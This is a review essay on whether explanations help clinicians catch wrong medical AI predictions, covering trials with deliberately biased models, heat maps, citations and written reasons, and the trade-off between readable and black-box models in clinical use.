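Before a classifier goes into use, an auditor can spend weeks testing it on thousands of past patients with established diagnoses, altering their data and counting its errors. A clinician has a few minutes to judge one prediction for one patient, and doesn't yet know the correct diagnosis. An explanation that helps the auditor may therefore be of little use to the clinician, although the FDA's condition on independent review rests on the assumption that professionals can judge a recommendation from its stated basis.

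An explanation succeeds if clinicians follow the classifier's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance or automation bias. Clinicians' average accuracy doesn't show whether they reject wrong advice, because a good classifier is usually right, so anything that makes clinicians follow it more often tends to raise the average. A fair test reports clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions. It also compares clinicians who see a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who see only the prediction, since a comparison with unaided clinicians would mix the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction.

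### A trial with a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong diagnosis in JAMA in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or more than one of these. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model, then six with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from a biased one. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also received explanations and 231 did not.

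The researchers deliberately built in the bias. One model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Another always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to the trial registration reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. The explanations were Grad-CAM heat maps, and clinicians saw one whenever the model's score for a disease was above 50 out of 100. The maps for the model that relied on age highlighted bones, which lose density in old people. The maps for the model that relied on weight highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

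Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Even at the top of that range, heat maps would have offset less than two thirds of the harm the model caused.

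Few clinicians acted on the fault, even though the maps showed it fairly plainly. A clinician who sees highlighted ribs still has to work out that the model was estimating age, and then that it was using age as a proxy for pneumonia. Heat maps from sound classifiers also quite often highlight areas outside the disease, so a clinician who distrusted the classifier whenever its map looked odd would reject a lot of good advice.

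Another approach is to hide doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases, measuring whether they chose the right treatments. For predictions that were wrong, or that the system would withhold as doubtful, accuracy was 62% when clinicians worked without AI and 50% when they saw the predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message left more patients untreated than clinicians who had no AI, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The study also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and a hospital would not have those diagnoses when using the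 system.

### Boxes, examples and lists of signs

Other studies of image explanations have had mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

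One experiment in that review compared two ways of explaining AI advice on chest X-rays. Researchers at Johns Hopkins gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Half the physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

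| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped physicians accept right advice but not reject wrong advice, where the difference was small and could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, a tendency the researchers call "simple trust". The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either type is better than none. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand, and a real classifier's maps would probably be less tidy.

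*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. The review reports that their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. A developer who compared only the first and last figures could advertise a six-point gain from "explainable AI", even though nearly all of it came from the predictions.

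The most favourable results concern melanoma. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for the signs dermatologists use, names the ones it finds and outlines them on the image. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs. 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well. The explanations raised their confidence and their trust in the system.

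*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a later experiment in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with predictions alone. That figure covers all the images, so it doesn't show whether the dermatologists rejected more of the system's mistakes. Explanations in dermatologists' own vocabulary may be easier to check than a heat map, since the dermatologist can look for the named sign on the skin.

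### Reasons and citations in words

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues examined correct and incorrect predictions separately in two large experiments. They randomly assigned people to one of four displays: the prediction and its confidence alone, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that is now several generations old. GPT-4V's reasons supported whatever the classifier had predicted, so for a harmless mole that the classifier labelled melanoma, it described irregularities that sounded like signs of cancer.

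In the first experiment, 623 laypeople tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the classifier diagnosed 10 of them correctly. Written reasons produced the largest gain when the classifier was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Participants trusted written reasons more than the other explanations, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

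The second experiment asked 153 primary care physicians to name the disease in photographs of 34 skin conditions, a much harder task. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that they improved most with the prediction alone and least with written reasons. Wrong advice did little harm to their accuracy, but only 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were right without AI, so there were few correct answers for it to change.

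Citations have a similar effect to written reasons. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that answers dermatology questions and links its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The links give evidence for an answer but don't explain how the model reached it. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, saw the model's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

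The researchers then looked at the cases in which following or rejecting the advice made a difference:

| Situation | Desired response | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | Switch to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

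The model was right more often when its sources supported its answer, so checking them was worthwhile. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians gave up a correct diagnosis. The counts are small, and the physicians' ratings of the sources were not random, since someone already leaning towards the model's answer may have read its sources more generously. All participants saw citations, so the study can't show what they would have done without them.

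### When the average rises and the dangerous cases get worse

Xu and colleagues' results for laypeople show how an explanation can raise average accuracy while making the classifier's mistakes more harmful. Suppose people judge 1,200 images, and the classifier is right about 1,000 of them and wrong about 200, the same proportion as in the experiment. With written reasons, accuracy rose by 13.4 points on images the classifier got right, or 134 more correct answers per 1,000. It fell by 21.1 points on the others, or 42 fewer per 200. The same calculation for all four displays gives:

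| Display | Classifier right (1,000 images) | Classifier wrong (200 images) | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +86 | −29 | +57 |
| Heat map | +95 | −31 | +64 |
| Similar images | +109 | −34 | +75 |
| Written reasons | +134 | −42 | +92 |

Written reasons give the best overall results. Compared with the prediction alone, they add 48 correct answers where the classifier is right and lose 13 where it is wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on the kind of errors involved. Most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles, so many of the 48 people would be spared needless worry or an unnecessary appointment. But if the 13 people had melanomas that they now dismissed, the average would be misleading.

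This trade-off also depends on how often the classifier is right. If it were right about only 600 of the 1,200 images, people would give 36 fewer correct answers with predictions alone than without the classifier, and 46 fewer with written reasons. Written reasons are better than the bare prediction only when the classifier's accuracy is above about 58%. These figures assume that people would react the same way to a less accurate classifier, though some would probably notice that its advice had become unreliable.

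In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall measure of appropriate reliance improved by two to four points, but the researchers warn against taking this as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from wrong.

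### Seeing how a simple model works

One might expect a readable model to do better, because its explanation is the model itself. The most careful test came from the non-medical apartment-price experiments mentioned earlier, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned 1,250 laypeople to a model with two or eight inputs and visible or hidden weights, or to no model. The displayed predictions were almost always the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

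People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people with the hidden eight-input model, but they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments. As with the three-bathroom apartment described earlier, visible weights led to worse estimates for a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and people without any model did best. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results.

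The researchers suspect that the weights distracted people from the strange layout. A doctor who knows the disease may spot an unusual patient more easily than a layperson spots an unusual apartment. Still, predicting what a model will do is evidently a different skill from noticing when it shouldn't be believed.

### Why the results differ

Expertise accounts for some of the disagreement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists received suggestions from a supposed AI product, 12 of which were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of even very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%, though inexperienced readers did worse, falling from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experts may also have less to gain. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a chest X-ray study in which annotations significantly improved the accuracy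 of internists and emergency doctors but not of radiologists. The 2024 preprint of the eye-tracking study, however, found no correlation between experience and the benefit of explanations.

Xu and colleagues found that both laypeople and physicians did worse with wrong advice when they saw it before forming an opinion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that even physicians were particularly deferential when written reasons were shown first. Clinicians who see an explanation before reaching a diagnosis have none of their own to compare it with, and may base their diagnosis on it.

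Some explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right. Even an accurate explanation can mislead. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), correct explanations of wrong AI advice led participants to agree with the advice. For example, a system might correctly point out a shadow on the lung but wrongly call it pneumonia. A clinician who checks the scan and sees the shadow may then accept the diagnosis as well.

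Time pressure probably makes it harder for clinicians to notice a wrong diagnosis, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links it to over-reliance in some of the studies it reviews. Few experiments recreate time pressure. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and only two took place in real clinics.

Finally, many studies measure trust instead of accuracy. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, four of seven imaging studies linked explanations to greater trust. One of these studies only asked 295 physicians about their attitudes. Greater trust is good only if the advice is reliable, and questionnaires can miss what people do. Physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment accepted advice with boxes more readily, but there was no clear sign that they considered it more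 useful.

### Running such a test in a hospital

A hospital can test its own classifier on past cases, without risk to patients:

1. Collect cases that played no part in the classifier's training and have a settled diagnosis. Include enough that the classifier gets wrong, especially errors the audit has revealed, such as a missed pneumothorax in a patient without a drain. Try the cases on a few doctors first. For a simulated intensive-care study of treatment advice, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that pilot doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of advice as safe or unsafe.

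2. Let every clinician diagnose a few cases without AI. Then randomly assign half of them to predictions alone and half to predictions with explanations, using the same cases for both groups.

3. Show the advice at the point where it would appear in practice. Asking for a first diagnosis makes it easy to count changed answers, but it may also protect clinicians from bad advice. If the real software shows its prediction at once, the test should do so too.

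4. Set a realistic time limit, with interruptions if possible, and use the clinicians who will work with the classifier, including the most junior.

5. Add some faulty explanations without announcing them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this for insulin doses by shuffling which contribution belonged to which input. If clinicians are equally persuaded by scrambled explanations, they aren't using the content. Tell them afterwards.

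6. Report accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, and separately for missed diseases and false alarms. To estimate the average effect in practice, weight the two groups of cases by how often the classifier is right at this hospital, because the test contains more errors than clinicians would normally meet.

7. Decide beforehand how large a fall in accuracy on the wrong predictions would be unacceptable. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% with a probability of 80% takes nearly 400 decisions in each group. If each clinician sees six wrong predictions, that means about 65 clinicians per group, and somewhat more because answers to the same case tend to be alike. Most hospitals would need partners. A smaller test can still reveal a large effect, such as the one in the mammography experiment, but if it finds no difference, the hospital shouldn't count on explanations to catch the classifier's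 mistakes.

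## Weighing accuracy against readability

A hospital loses nothing by choosing a readable model that is as accurate as a black box. If the readable model is less accurate, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the black box would have got right, and the hospital has to decide whether being able to read and correct the model is worth the additional errors. The difference in accuracy varies a lot between kinds of data, so it makes sense to measure it before debating that trade-off.

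### Measuring the cost on one's own patients

A fair comparison changes the type of model and nothing else:

1. Give both models the same patients and the same inputs. Otherwise the comparison partly measures the inputs, as it did when logistic regression received the pneumonia patients' laboratory values only as ranges.

2. Tune both models with equal effort. Training programs have many settings, and a developer who tries fifty combinations for one model and a single one for the other favours the first. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe a case of this. An earlier benchmark had found that an additive model built from neural networks could beat the explainable boosting machine, but it had not allowed the explainable boosting machine any pair terms. When Billa and colleagues tuned both models, the explainable boosting machine often did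 better.

3. Choose strong competitors. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, list 45 tabular foundation models, and the newest version of TabPFN can learn from up to a million patients. A comparison with boosted trees alone may make readability look cheaper than it is.

4. Decide in advance how large a difference would matter. The heart-attack survey used a margin of 0.005 in AUC, but a clinic can base its margin on the number of missed cases it would tolerate.

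5. Compare calibration as well as AUC, and count each model's errors at the threshold the clinic will use.

6. Repeat the comparison at another hospital. A lead of 0.004 at home is unimportant if one of the models loses 0.05 elsewhere.

An AUC gap of 0.004 means that the better model correctly ranks four more pairs of patients in every thousand. That isn't the same as four more correct diagnoses per thousand patients, because both patients in a pair may be well above the threshold, and swapping their order then changes nobody's treatment. The clinic therefore also has to count each model's errors.

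### Named inputs

Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models using 387,407 visits to a Boston emergency department. The models predict whether staff will admit a patient, which is a decision about care and not a diagnosis. Two hours after arrival, each model received information such as the patient's age, urgency, vital signs, number of regular medicines and drugs dispensed so far, but no laboratory results. The test set contained 77,481 visits by patients from the most recent period, 2017 to 2019:

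| Model | AUC | Correctly ranked pairs per 1,000 | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7420 | 742 | 0.668 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8168 | 817 | 0.760 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8208 | 821 | 0.766 |

The explainable boosting machine achieved about 95% of the improvement that boosted trees made over logistic regression. Straight lines fit these data badly because the risk of admission climbs steeply over the first five regular medicines and levels off above 15. The risk is also higher when the gap between the two blood-pressure readings is very narrow or very wide.

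The 95% interval for the difference between the explainable boosting machine and the boosted trees runs from 0.0015 to 0.0065, so the boosted trees are almost certainly better, though only slightly. The two models would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.01 but not with a margin of 0.005. Şakiroğlu and Çolak don't mention setting a margin in advance, so readers have to choose their own.

The true gap could also be smaller or larger. The researchers tuned the boosted trees but only list the settings of the explainable boosting machine, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. They report calibration and error counts only for the readable model, so we don't know how many patients the gap affects. The test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients.

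Correcting the calibration made the model slightly harder to read. The researchers adjusted its output with a step-shaped curve (isotonic regression), which improved the Brier score from 0.218 to 0.185. The sum of the terms still determines how patients rank, but a reader also needs the curve to convert that sum into the final probability.

Including the drugs that staff dispensed as inputs mattered more than the choice between these two models. Without them, the AUC of the explainable boosting machine fell to 0.8094, a loss of 0.0074, which is almost twice the gap between this readable model and the black box. The drugs dispensed partly reflect what the doctor already plans to do.

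The small gap agrees with the earlier results for pneumonia deaths, heart attacks and strokes, where additive models did about as well as black boxes.

Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues found similar results in a 2019 review of 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods for clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, AUC did not differ on average. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, the machine-learning methods did better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85. Careless testing may therefore explain much of their apparent accuracy advantage over simple models. Plain logistic regression can still do much worse when effects are strongly curved and nobody has transformed the inputs to allow for that, as in the emergency study.

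Billa and colleagues compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets from many fields. They included no black boxes, so their results help a developer choose between readable models but don't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing one over a black box. They tested the seven classifiers among these methods on 79 two-class datasets. The explainable boosting machine had a slight lead in F1, and naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent, usually did worst. The results of the other five overlapped. The size of a dataset, its number of inputs and the balance between its classes did not reliably predict which method would do best, so developers have to try several.

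Readable models can also take longer to train. One program searched for the best possible small decision tree. Its trees were much smaller than those from the usual greedy method and about as accurate, but training took roughly a hundred times as long. Billa and colleagues found that symbolic regression predicted quantities about as well as the explainable boosting machine, but they did not test it on classification, so the result is little evidence of how well evolved formulas would work for diagnosis.

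### Images and free text

An image has no named inputs until a person or program extracts them. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, therefore distinguishes strong interpretability, where the whole model is a regression or a small tree, from moderate interpretability, where developers build readable parts into a deep network. Grote doubts that strongly interpretable models can replace deep networks that do very well on clinical tasks. The first models shown to match medical experts at reading images were all deep networks.

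Moderate readability has reduced accuracy little, if at all, in the few direct comparisons so far. The two-stage model for knee X-rays did slightly better than an ordinary network, and the prototype model for breast masses did slightly worse than a black box. The breast-mass comparison used so few images that the true gap could be much larger or zero.

Grote describes another design, BagNet, which scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores. A reader can see exactly how much each patch contributed, and BagNet was nearly as accurate as the best deep networks on a large collection of everyday photographs. However, nobody can interpret the network that scores the patches. Adding up patch scores is also poorly suited to findings that depend on the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

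Benchmarks may exaggerate what deep networks gain in practice. Grote cites a medical imaging review that found the top tenth of models on one benchmark gave unstable results on another. Some of their lead may have come from overfitting to the first benchmark.

For free text, the figures are harder to interpret. Şakiroğlu and Çolak mention an earlier model of emergency admissions that used keywords from clinical notes and had an AUC of at least 0.93. That is 0.11 above the AUC of their own readable model, but the earlier model also used laboratory results and socioeconomic data and covered different patients. A fair test would give the same keywords to an additive model as named inputs. It would also check whether the notes already contained the doctor's decision, as the surgeons' notes about discharge did.

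### Many equally accurate models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop RiskSLIM and the prototype model for breast masses, argues that hospitals should not use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no readable model can match it. Her argument rests partly on the Rashomon effect, where many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

Clinical data are limited and noisy, so small differences between models hardly affect their AUC. A model can rank patients almost identically whether it uses creatinine, urea or both, and whether it starts raising the risk at age 65 or 67. With forty inputs, such choices produce an enormous number of models within a few thousandths of the best AUC. Some of them are probably simple enough to read, so a developer should look for one before accepting a black box.

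According to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. Developers who can see what a model does can correct the data and train a better version. In practice, that improvement may matter more than a small difference in accuracy between two methods.

By this argument, a readable model is likely but not guaranteed. The argument can fail when the evidence lies in combinations of many inputs. Suppose a patient has a disease whenever an odd number of three findings are present, and each finding occurs independently in half of all patients. Knowing one or two of the findings leaves the probability at 50%, so an additive model with pair terms does no better than chance. A decision tree with eight leaves classifies everyone correctly, but with twenty findings the tree would need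 more than a million leaves. The rule "an odd number of findings" is easy to state, but a program that searches only for curves or trees can't find it in that form. Real diseases are unlikely to behave like this, but pixels do to some extent, because a bright pixel means little without its neighbours.

Two models with equal AUCs can still classify patients differently, as the ovarian tumour models did, so choosing the readable one can change which patients have surgery. All the accurate models may also share a fault. For example, if the inputs include billing codes that reveal the diagnosis, the best-scoring readable models will use them too.

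Grote adds that the claim that readability does not reduce accuracy is empirical. A new kind of network could disprove it for any particular task.

### Is proven reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London puts accuracy first. As Hatherley and colleagues report, London mainly compares classifiers with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients need treatments and diagnoses that work, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". London would test classifiers the way researchers test drugs, preferably in randomised trials, and allow each one only for the decisions on which it had proved accurate. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast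 cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise.

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). If a model predicts that a patient will die within 24 hours and treatment can no longer help, staff need to call the family. To do so, they only need to know that nine of the model's last ten such predictions were right.

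This works for Shah's example because the prediction doesn't change the patient's treatment. But in the pneumonia project, testing the model on more hospital patients would only have confirmed the low predicted risk for people with asthma. To expose the danger, a trial would have had to send home the patients the model rated low-risk, and some people with asthma might have died before it ended. The doctors recognised the problem by reading one rule, without putting any patients at risk.

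Grote also points out that a drug that works in a trial will often work for similar patients elsewhere, whereas a classifier can fail at another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Readable models can also fail at new hospitals. The prototype model for breast masses, Grote's main example of a promising design, later raised false alarms on most of the benign images from Emory.

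Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general position, which they call computational reliabilism. Doctors are justified in trusting a black box if its results come from a process that is right most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can support that belief:

- tests against known solutions and real data;
- checks that the results aren't an artefact of the model's simplifications;
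- a record of earlier successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma don't think an explanation can replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, users need a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque.

That is a good objection to heat maps and LIME, but it doesn't apply to an additive model, because the curves are the calculation itself. Durán and Jongsma also suspect that insisting on readable models would defeat the purpose of using AI, but the small gaps in accuracy for named inputs suggest otherwise. Grote considers their four conditions promising but too vague to apply. The conditions set no minimum accuracy, and under the formal definition a model could count as reliable because it was slightly better than a poor predecessor.

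Durán and Jongsma accept that trusting a result doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose a reliable model warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both could say they were putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons to fear black boxes. Knowing the basis of the warning could help the doctors decide. A recent fall in blood pressure would be a stronger reason to treat immediately than a low birth weight, which they already knew about.

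### Is some accuracy worth giving up?

Hatherley and colleagues agree that black boxes could benefit patients but reject a general rule that accuracy comes first. A correct diagnosis from a classifier helps only if the doctor acts on it, and people are more likely to reject advice from a program that seems opaque. Suppose a black box could help doctors catch 20 additional cancers a year, and a readable model could help them catch 18. If doctors follow the black box's advice 80% of the time and the readable model's 90% of the time, they catch 16 additional cancers with the black box and 16.2 with the readable model.

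Accuracy also matters less for some uses. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted software that would only point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. These users may care more about why the software picked an area than whether it is always right.

The calculation above depends on doctors following readable models more often, and the evidence for that is weak. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing a simple model's weights did not make people follow it more closely. Clinicians in the studies of explanations often followed wrong advice, and greater trust would make that worse. The public does not clearly prefer readable models in medicine either. In a study of citizens' juries that Hatherley and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other areas.

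Although Grote doubts that simple models can replace deep networks, he considers readable design the most promising approach. He would rather have a model that people understand reasonably well and that behaves steadily in different hospitals than one that does brilliantly under some conditions and fails badly under others. He accepts that this preference is partly a value judgement. It also assumes that readable models are more stable, which the Emory results give reason to doubt.

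### Explanations of single predictions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to give doctors the reassurance they want about individual patients. Adding explanations to a black box may therefore not spare a hospital the choice between accuracy and readability. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems and to find their flaws.

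Others think this gives up too much. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help users understand a black box, make clinicians using it more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) re-examine the criticisms and defend the need for explanations.

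The evidence so far fits Ghassemi's view better. SHAP helped researchers find the surgeons' discharge plans in clinical notes, but explanations have not reliably helped clinicians judge individual patients.

The case for requiring an explanation is strongest when no clinician checks the result. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds good reasons to discourage black boxes that act autonomously, but not to discourage all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

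### A choice between two models for one clinic

A hypothetical heart clinic sees 1,000 breathless patients a year, of whom 100 have heart failure. It wants a classifier to choose which patients get an ultrasound scan within days and which wait several weeks. The clinic accepts up to nine unnecessary early scans for each early scan of a patient with heart failure, so it sets the threshold for an early scan at a 10% predicted risk of heart failure.

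Two vendors offer models that use the same 25 inputs. Both models are well calibrated. If the scores of patients with and without heart failure follow bell curves of equal width, the AUCs correspond to these results:

| Measure | Additive model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| Patients with heart failure scanned early, out of 100 | 76 | 77 |
| Unnecessary early scans, out of 900 | 215 | 209 |

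Choosing the additive model leads to one more delayed diagnosis and six more unnecessary scans a year. If nine unnecessary scans count as much as one delayed diagnosis, that is equivalent to about 1.7 more delayed diagnoses a year.

The clinic can't be sure of this figure. If it tested both models on 2,000 past patients, 200 of them with heart failure, the 90% interval for the difference in AUC could easily run from −0.005 to 0.021. At the upper end, the loss from using the additive model would be equivalent to about four delayed diagnoses a year.

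Reading the model could help the clinic find errors that come from its records. Diuretics relieve the breathlessness of heart failure. Some past patients may have felt so much better on these drugs that nobody confirmed the diagnosis, and the records would then list them as healthy. A model trained on those records could associate diuretics with a lower risk of heart failure. The test scores wouldn't reveal the error, because the test labels would contain it too. Suppose the error would delay ten diagnoses a year. A cardiologist who saw a negative term for diuretics would probably question it, and the clinic could delete the term.

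Being able to read the model is worth the loss in accuracy if the chance of finding such a fault, which the clinic would otherwise miss, is more than 17%. At the upper end of the interval, the chance would have to exceed about 40%.

That chance depends on what else the clinic can do. The vendor of the boosted trees lets staff enter only one patient at a time. They could compare a few pairs of patients who differ only in diuretic use, but they could not search all 25 inputs for unsuspected faults. Hospital records contain enough patterns of this kind that 17% seems a modest requirement, so the clinic should choose the additive model.

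If the vendor allowed thousands of queries, the boosted trees would be the better choice. A script found every planted fault in the stroke models by sending that many queries, so reading the model would probably add little.

A larger gap in accuracy would also change the decision. With an AUC of 0.80, the additive model would find 72 of the 100 patients with heart failure and lead to 248 unnecessary scans. Compared with the boosted trees, that is equivalent to about nine more delayed diagnoses a year. To justify choosing the additive model, reading it would have to be almost certain to expose a fault that delayed ten diagnoses. In that case the clinic should buy the boosted trees and make bulk queries a condition of the contract.
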